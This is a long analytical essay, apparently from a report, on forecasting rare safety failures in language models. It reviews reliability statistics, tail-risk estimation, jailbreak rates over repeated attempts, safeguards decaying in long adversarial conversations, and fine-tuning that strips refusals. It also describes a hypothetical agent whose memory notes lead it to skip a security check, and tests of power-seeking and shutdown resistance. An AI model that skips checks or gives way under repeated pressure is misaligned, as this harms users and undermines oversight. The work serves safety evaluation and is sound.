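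## Can a short test forecast failures over many more uses?

Raising the use rate carries over from hardware to AI better than other ways to speed up a test, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. But a good model may finish the whole test with no failures to count, and a popular model may handle more queries in a day than its developer can afford to test.

### What a clean test proves

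Suppose each conversation fails with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So if a model gets through n conversations without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, that bound is about 1 in 1,000.

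For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the figures for emergency systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong. Showing that such a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing less than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

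For any n, a clean test as large as the deployment still allows a failure rate that would cause an average of three failures in deployment. If the assistant gets three years' worth of conversations, 10.95 million, in a two-week test and none of them goes wrong, p is below about 1 in 3.65 million. At that rate, three years of real use would still bring three failures on average. Getting the chance of even one failure below 5% would require a clean test about 60 times as large as the deployment.

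If the test finds a failure, the developer may repair the program badly and make it worse by any amount. Littlewood's conservative advice is therefore to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the runs without a failure since the repair.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than 10^(−9) failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't an absurd requirement, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they conclude that testing could not show that software meets it.

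They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculated that its chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has only a 50% chance of lasting another t₀ hours. For the same chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years. An observer who already trusts the program needs less evidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that prior trust. In one of their examples, a tester who can run a program for only 1,000 hours wants to show that its median life is a million hours, and has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

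Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed a 10^(−9) probability of failure on a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

They also worked out when a faster test would help. The expected test time is the number of inputs per mission times the time to test one input, divided by the allowed probability of failure. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. So a fast test can establish extreme reliability only for a program that receives very few inputs in service.

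AI systems fall at both ends of this range. A small clinic's chatbot may handle a few thousand conversations in total, and its developer can easily run 60 times as many in testing. For a hosted model with billions of queries a day, a test as large as the deployment would take about as much computing as the deployment.

Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't make a short test enough to forecast failures over many more uses, because the common faults turn up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Combining several safeguards doesn't solve the problem either, unless someone can show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two of them would fail together about once in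 10^10 hours if their failures were independent. If the actual rate were once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

### Tests that resemble each other

The 3/n bound also requires independent tests, and prompts for AI models often aren't independent. A developer may generate 100,000 prompts from 50 templates. If the model's response depends mostly on the template, the test amounts to about 50 trials, and the bound is 3/50, or 6%, instead of 0.003%.

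Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out the extreme case, in which every test has the same result as the first. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so a longer test provides no more evidence than a single one. They also calculate the lowest confidence that a sceptical assessor could justify. If the assessor allows for even a small chance that successes cluster, this confidence rises with the first clean tests, reaches a peak, and then falls towards zero. The fall makes some sense, because after a very long run without failures the assessor should start to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the method for checking answers is missing failures.

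### A refusal is a matter of degree

Littlewood and Strigini gave a deeper reason why methods that work for hardware are hard to apply to software. An engineer can build a part to withstand more load than it will meet, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. But software fails on specific combinations of events, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no general quantity that corresponds to load.

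A language model normally picks each word of its reply at random from a set of probabilities, so the same dangerous question may get 9,999 refusals and one real answer. Even when the model handles a query safely, testers can therefore measure how likely it was to fail, much as they can measure the tread left on a tyre.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one reply to each question. They asked five models that had been trained to refuse 313 harmful questions, without using a jailbreak. For each question, they generated one reply by always choosing the most likely next word, then randomly sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply.

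| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

By the usual test, Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B. Over 10,000 replies, Llama-3.1-8B answers nearly three times as many of the questions.

If a question has probability p of drawing a harmful reply on each attempt, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which climbs quickly once k passes 1/p. Across a set of questions, p varies over many orders of magnitude, so the share that has drawn a harmful reply rises gradually as k grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Hughes and colleagues in which the share of a benchmark that got past a model's safeguards grew predictably with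 the number of attempts. The paper itself forecasts what happens when people send more *different* queries.

### How the forecast works

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with a set of test queries of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to learn how to make a certain poison. For each query they measure the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many replies and count those that show the behaviour, or compute the model's probability of producing one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation.

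They then turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a billion scores −3.03, one in a million scores −2.63, and one half scores 0.37. The reason for this odd scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima. The highest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, which is a reason to try it but not a proof.

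Next they take the ten highest scores and fit the line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast a deployment of n queries, they look for the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line above it and is presumably a mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which tested the same method, has a plus sign there. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

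The straight line can be written in terms of p as −log p = C·n^(−k), where k = −1/a. This is a power law like Basquin's, and its forecasts also depend heavily on an estimated exponent.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−9) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent, ignoring its minus sign, has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. Under the law, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value.

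| Queries | Exponent | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | about 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | about 0.017 |

The fitted constants here are a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −21.8. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% for the worst of the first 100 queries instead of one in a billion.

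A developer who tested 1,000 queries of this kind once each would almost certainly see no failures. From the 3/n bound, the developer could then conclude only that the average query fails less than 0.3% of the time. The forecast uses the same queries to estimate that the next 99,000 probably include one that produces a failure about once in 500 tries.

Even if the worst query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply, many queries together can make one likely. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance by drawing probabilities at random from the measured scores and the extended line.

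### How well it predicted

The main experiment covered 19 requests for dangerous information, 10 about chemical substances and 9 about biological ones. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, mostly as the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it.

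On average, the line's forecast of the worst probability was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the baseline. It was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low make a dangerous model look safe, and the line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Some forecasts were much worse than the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. How far the forecast extended mattered less. With 1,000 test queries, the error was 1.3 for a deployment of 10,000 queries and 1.2 for one of 90,000.

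The method did better where probabilities were higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full replies per query and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, though probabilities that large leave less room for error. The line also predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query worked more than half the time but no test query had. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Those forecasts were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's error.

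This is the best evidence for extrapolation in AI testing, and it covers much larger extrapolations than the factor of 10 that Evans thought reasonable for hardware. But every "deployment" in these experiments was small enough to run, at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. I disagree that this is slight, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude.

 

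A small error in the exponent greatly changes the forecast over that distance. In the example above, the worst query reaches a 50% chance of success after about 24 billion queries. If the measurement at 1,000 queries had been 10^(−6.5) instead of 10^(−6), the forecast would be about 2.8 trillion. A service that receives a billion such queries a day would reach the first total in 24 days and the second in more than seven years.

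### Cheaper measurements

The chance of one fixed sentence is a crude measure, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Sampling full replies is more realistic but takes many samples when harmful replies are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by shifting its internal activity towards compliance. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful reply one time in 10 and the original produces it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

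This is probably the closest thing AI testing has to a sound overstress test. An engineer who overloads a bracket has to estimate the exponent that converts the result to normal service, but here the tester can calculate the conversion for every reply. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions, with models that don't reason before they answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a different estimator and suggests using its results as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

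### Will the deployment queries be like the test queries?

Better measurements don't help if people send the deployed model different queries from those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest taking test queries from past usage or a small public trial, but note that a trial can't account for changes over time. Their simulated attackers also never adjusted a query after a refusal, which real attackers do.

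Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%. They also showed that estimates from 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But that forecast covered only a little more than twice as many questions as it was based on, and because they split the questions at random, versions of the same question could be in both groups.

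Schwarzer and Niekum ran a harder test, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 messages and forecast the worst result among 2,050. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

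This differs sharply from the earlier results, where about two thirds of the forecasts were not too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests three sources of error that could explain the difference. Random noise in the top ten scores tends to raise the forecast. The tail may curve away from the straight line, which can raise or lower the forecast. The deployment may also contain a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which lowers the forecast. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, so their queries were probably much more alike than messages from the public.

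A rare kind of query can make a forecast wrong in the same way as a failure mechanism that a materials test hides. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Checking that the test queries resemble real ones on average isn't enough to prevent this. They prove that two sets of queries can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough.

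Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the line fitted to a small set of prompts correctly predicts the worst result in a large set, much as an engineer might prefer an alloy whose fatigue life is easy to predict. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. On the WildChat messages, a gentler version of the training cut that error about threefold. A model might learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, so they sampled thousands of longer replies and found no leaks. But they trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on kinds of prompt that the training had included.

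Another response is to define the distribution of prompts exactly and make claims only about that distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of words and estimate how often such a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long reply. They do this in stages, raising the length threshold each time. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through four thresholds, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000, but the tester only has to measure a one-in-ten event at each stage. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to model weights, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

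Eshra and colleagues' estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use. By contrast, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which they also discuss, measures behaviour in conversations that resemble real ones, but it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

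## Do safeguards weaken over long conversations and stored memory?

Single-question tests do not show how earlier exchanges in a conversation affect a model's safeguards. Those exchanges matter because people who want something a model has refused tend to ask again. If each message weakens a safeguard slightly, a conversation resembles a fatigue test, with turns in place of load cycles, and a tester could measure how many turns it takes for the safeguard to fail.

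Turns do damage if the hazard (the chance of failing at the next turn, given no failure so far) rises during the conversation. Suppose the hazard is 10% at every turn. Then 0.9^8, or 43%, of conversations get through eight turns without failing. If the hazard instead starts at 3% and rises by two percentage points a turn, 43% also get through eight turns, so a test that records only whether each conversation failed by turn eight can't distinguish the two cases. But by turn 16, 19% of conversations survive with the constant hazard and 4% with the rising one.

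### Talking a model out of a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, estimated this hazard for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They started with 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, they sent up to eight follow-up messages to try to change its answer. In one message they only asked whether the model was sure. In others they insulted it, claimed expertise or suggested a wrong answer. A conversation failed at the first turn, T, at which the model gave up the correct answer. If the model kept the correct answer for all eight turns, the conversation's lifetime was known only to be longer than the test, as with a specimen that doesn't break in a fatigue test.

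This failure is not a breach of a safety rule. A model that wrongly gives way on a question about microeconomics may still refuse to help build a weapon, so the experiment is useful here mainly for its method. The hazard at turn t is

h(t) = Pr(T = t, given T ≥ t),

and the share of conversations that survive to turn t is the product (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

To find out what raises the hazard, Li and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between consecutive messages. Large jumps in meaning went with early failure. In a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each circumstance, the factor for such jumps averaged about 4.7 for GPT-4o, though the effect changed over the course of the conversation. Accelerated failure time models, which stretch or shrink the lifetime much as an acceleration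 factor does, predicted survival better. A larger total distance covered since the start of the conversation lengthened survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the model. Li and colleagues call gradual change protective and suggest that models adapt to it.

I doubt this conclusion. Conversations that survive longer have more turns in which to accumulate distance, so a large total may result from survival rather than cause it. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most total change had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, compared with nearly eight for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. All the follow-ups came from eight templates, so the distance between two messages depends mostly on which templates they used, and some sudden jumps may do harm only because they introduce a more persuasive message.

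The average hazard among surviving conversations can also fall without any conversation becoming safer. Suppose half the conversations have a 30% chance of failing at each turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The average hazard is 16% at the first turn. By the ninth turn, most of the higher-risk conversations have failed, and the average among the rest is about 4%.

The fitted model was still useful as a warning system. Li and colleagues tested it on 140 conversations they had held back. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't.

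### Asking again for something harmful

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured safety itself in three open-weight models, using one harmful request for specialized medical advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier judged every reply. For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed all 2,048 paths. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request, each with 51 replies from the model.

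The table shows the share of safe replies. The last column gives the share predicted for reply 51 from replies 1 and 6 alone, using a power law, the kind of curve engineers use for metal fatigue.

| Model and request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 | Predicted for reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 16% |
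| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 24% |

The predictions are fairly close, and where they miss, they are too pessimistic. If GPT-OSS-20B had instead kept losing the same proportion of its safe replies every five turns, only about 0.1% of its replies to the medical request would have been safe by the end. But it's easy to pick a power law once the results are known, and there were only two requests.

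The measured decline could also occur without damage that builds up. Suppose a model that has just refused gives in 15% of the time on its next reply, and a model that has just given in goes back to refusing 5% of the time. Starting from 100%, the share of safe replies falls to 50% by reply 6 and levels off at 25%, close to the measured values. In this example the model's behaviour depends only on its last reply, so the length of the conversation has no effect of its own. Salmani and Lewis found that safety kept falling slowly after the early drop, which is some evidence for a longer-lasting effect. They also found that the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful while the model's replies got worse, so harsher messages can't be the whole explanation. They don't claim that length alone caused the decline, because earlier requests and concessions also accumulated as the conversations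 went on.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extends survival analysis to agents. An automated attacker tried to get agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks, using up to ten plans of up to ten turns each. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much of the task an agent completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16 with a single prompt to 32 with the full set of plans, and Qwen3-Next's rose from 35 to 73. The scores for the full set are the highest over all the plans, so some of the increase comes from having more attempts.

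The researchers fitted a Cox model to the time before an agent first completed a harmful plan, and used it to compare languages. Attacks in Telugu were less likely to succeed against Qwen3-Next than attacks in English, while attacks in Urdu were more likely to succeed against Gemini 3 Flash. But "time" is the number of plans tried, and each plan starts a new conversation history. The hazard at the seventh plan is therefore the risk in a seventh new conversation, so it doesn't measure the effect of loading the same specimen repeatedly, as a fatigue test would.

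### "Fatigue" within a single reply

Two papers from 2026 use the word "fatigue" for a decline in the quality of a model's output. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, define a Fatigue Index that they calculate after each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. It is a weighted sum of three signals: how little attention the model pays to the original prompt (40%), how abnormally certain or uncertain it is about the next token (35%), and how far its internal state has moved from where it started (25%).

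They studied nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and limited each output to 120 tokens (roughly 90 English words). In their main experiments, the index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then more slowly. It correlated strongly with repetition over a whole output (about 0.82 to 0.86), but the first 20 tokens gave a correlation of only about 0.4. An early reading therefore predicted the next hundred tokens poorly, and is an even weaker basis for predicting months of service.

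Marwah and colleagues describe the term as an analogy and warn against using the index as a general indicator of safety. One of their own results supports this warning, because Llama-2-13B-Chat scored as fatigued for falling into stock refusals, which is bad for users but is not a failure to refuse.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) calls one of a model's limits "fatigue capacity" and provides better evidence that something builds up. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini copy lists of up to 10,240 unrelated words while replacing certain words by rule. The model lost its place or stopped early in 995 of 2,958 requests.

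Each doubling of the length multiplied the odds of a failure by about 11. If the model's risk of losing its place were the same on every line, doubling the length would only roughly double the odds, as long as failures were rare. When the model had to replace every word, Kutomanov's fitted formula gives a failure rate of about 5% for 80 words, 37% for 160 and 86% for 320. A constant risk that gave 5% at 80 words would give only about 19% at 320. Kutomanov also analysed where the failures occurred and concluded that the risk grows as the answer progresses.

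This hazard rises with use, as it does for a part that wears out. But Kutomanov tested only one model, from 2024, and the failure was losing its place in a list of meaningless words. Those 320 words are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how much conversation it takes before a model stops refusing dangerous requests.

### Decline that depends on the model

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it may give an answthat its safeguards should have prevented.

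Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the figure does not estimate reliability in ordinary use.

Agents that work for hours or days on one task have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept one model aligned for longer. This helps users but makes extrapolation harder. If training can change the rate of decline this much, a curve measured on one model may be useless for its successor, just as an S-N curve for one alloy is useless for another.

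Responses may not get worse at all in some long conversations. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that responses to follow-up questions declined most for sensitive subjects such as self-harm, family and health, with large differences between models. Responses to harmless prompts stayed nearly level. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which tested factual accuracy, Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer. One of the other models became less accurate and gave fewer "I don't know" answers. A single number of "safe turns" for all models and subjects would therefore be meaningless.

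### The same messages in a different order

Miner's rule, which adds up the fraction of life that each load uses, could be tested on conversations quite cheaply. Suppose a tester repeats a mild challenge, such as "Are you sure?", and half the conversations fail by turn 20. With a firmer challenge, half fail by turn 5. Under the rule, each mild message uses up 1/20 of the conversation's life and each firm one uses up 1/5. Four of each add up to

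4/20 + 4/5 = 1,

so half the conversations should fail by the eighth turn, whichever messages come first.

The tester then runs 1,000 conversations with the mild messages first and 1,000 with the firm ones first. If the rule holds, about 500 should fail in each group, and a difference of more than about 45 would be hard to explain by chance. The eight templates that Li and colleagues used would be convenient loads, and replacing the exam question with a harmful request would make this a safety test.

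Even if the order made no difference, that wouldn't prove that the messages do cumulative damage. If each type of message had a fixed chance of causing a failure wherever it came, the chance of surviving all eight turns would be a product of eight numbers, which is the same in any order. With the values above, it would be (1/2)^(4/20 + 4/5) = 1/2, as Miner's rule predicts. To tell the two explanations apart, the tester has to check whether the hazard rises from turn to turn in the runs that repeat a single message. It would be best to use many copies of the same starting conversation, because a mixture of fragile and sturdy ones can hide a rising hazard.

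A tester can also save a conversation at turn 20 and continue it a thousand times, with a different next message each time. Laboratories can't do this in durability tests of physical parts, because they can't make exact copies of a half-cracked bracket.

I expect the rule to fail for many harmful requests, because it assigns each message a fixed share of the harm regardless of the other messages, and the harm often comes from their combination. In its account of long-running models, OpenAI points out that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Adding up the harm of the separate steps would give a total close to zero.

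### What a fresh start repairs

If the system keeps no memory, opening a new conversation reverses this weakening, and the model is as likely to refuse as it was on the first day. Restarting the Patriot reset its clock in a similar way. Metal fatigue is different because a crack remains after the load comes off.

Some of the decline can be repaired without starting a new conversation. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes MMMT-IF, which tested whether three models followed formatting rules, such as rules about sentence length, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The average share of rules they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so much of the decline apparently occurred because the models failed to find rules that were still in the text. A model that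 has already made a harmful concession may be harder to correct than one that has missed a formatting rule.

Because a new conversation resets the model, a test has to count the number of conversations and the length of each one separately. An operator who ends every conversation after 20 replies doesn't need to know how the model behaves at reply 51. This limit is like retiring a turbine disk after a set number of flights, except that the operator doesn't have to buy a replacement.

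Someone who chats with a companion app for six months might exchange 5,000 messages with it. A simulated user could get through them in about 14 hours at ten seconds an exchange. Writing 5,000 messages like those a real person would send over six months is harder, especially if the person's mood and beliefs change in response to the model.

Starting a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones can be dangerous, because it also erases warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a person who shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation, then makes a related request in another that may look harmless on its own. To address this, OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

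In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, these updates improved safe responses across several conversations by 52% in cases about harming others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that uses it.

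### Memory that lasts

Persistent memory can therefore make a system safer, but it also removes the automatic reset. For example, an agent might save a note after each job about what worked. If it once skipped a security check and the job went well, it may write a note recommending that it skip the check next time. Each later success would then add another note in favour of skipping it. An attacker could get the same result by planting a false memory, the risk that Pan and colleagues pointed out.

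The conversation experiments by Li and colleagues and by Salmani and Lewis don't measure the effect of stored memory, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. A curve showing decline over 51 replies therefore can't predict what happens over 51 jobs with a shared memory, where the agent keeps only selected notes and may retrieve different ones each time.

A tester could measure the effect directly by saving copies of an agent's memory after 10, 100 and 1,000 ordinary jobs. The tester would then give the same set of dangerous requests to the agent with each saved memory and with an empty one. To separate the effect of the notes' content from that of their length, the tester would also need an agent with an equal amount of irrelevant text. If refusals fell from 99% with an empty memory to 97% after 100 jobs and 90% after 1,000, but stayed at 99% with irrelevant text, the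 stored experience would be causing the drop. The test could take days instead of months, but the 1,000 jobs would have to resemble the agent's real work, including the occasional job that goes wrong.

Even this damage is reversible in principle. The operator can delete the bad notes or restore an earlier copy of the memory, but someone first has to notice the problem and work out when it began. Wiping the whole memory is simpler, but it also erases useful experience, which operators who pay for an agent that learns on the job will be reluctant to lose. If a developer has meanwhile trained the model on those same jobs, clearing the memory won't help, because the training has already changed the model's weights.

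## How much further training does a safeguard survive?

Fine-tuning is the closest thing in AI to a fatigue test. In each training step, the training program shifts the model's weights slightly so that the model better fits a small batch of examples. The shift persists, like a fatigue crack, and a tester can count steps as an engineer counts load cycles. If the tester defines failure as a threshold, such as complying with more than half of a fixed set of dangerous requests, the safeguard's life would be the number of steps it takes the model to reach that threshold.

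### Harmless data, fewer refusals

Companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents often make it less safe without meaning to. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a single pass over harmless training data in up to five subjects. Before and after, they measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table shows the starting refusal rate and the change in percentage points.

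| Model | Refusals at start | Maths | Programming | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than before. Fine-tuning on programming data cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78% to 14%, but the same subject and recipe left Qwen3-4B's rate almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

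This can happen even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Training rewards the model only for matching the new examples, in which the assistant normally does what the user asks. Nothing rewards the model for still refusing, so training can overwrite whatever produces the refusals. One explanation for why this happens so easily is that refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal structure, which broad changes to the weights tend to disturb. Seth and colleagues note that researchers dispute this explanation, because another group could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. If the two are entangled, a developer can't protect refusals just by shielding one part of the model during fine-tuning.

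Whether a model fails also depends on which prompts it is tested with. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% in another, so it would pass the first and fail the second if the threshold were 50%. In a case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals on general benchmarks fell by only 4 points. But it refused none of the prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, and 96% of its responses to those prompts cited characteristics such as sex or religion.

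The company can undo this damage by going back to the original file, or it can try to repair the new one. One repair method raised the refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 14% to 99%, above the original model's 78%. The repaired model may be refusing too often, and the average doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones.

### A safeguard built to survive training

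People who want a dangerous model can download open weights and fine-tune them on harmful data. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build a safeguard that would survive such fine-tuning. They applied their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially scored 70.5% on multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. In the first stage, they scrambled the model's internal representation of dangerous text. In each of the second stage's 750 rounds, they simulated 64-step fine-tuning attacks on the model and then adjusted its weights so that such attacks would achieve less.

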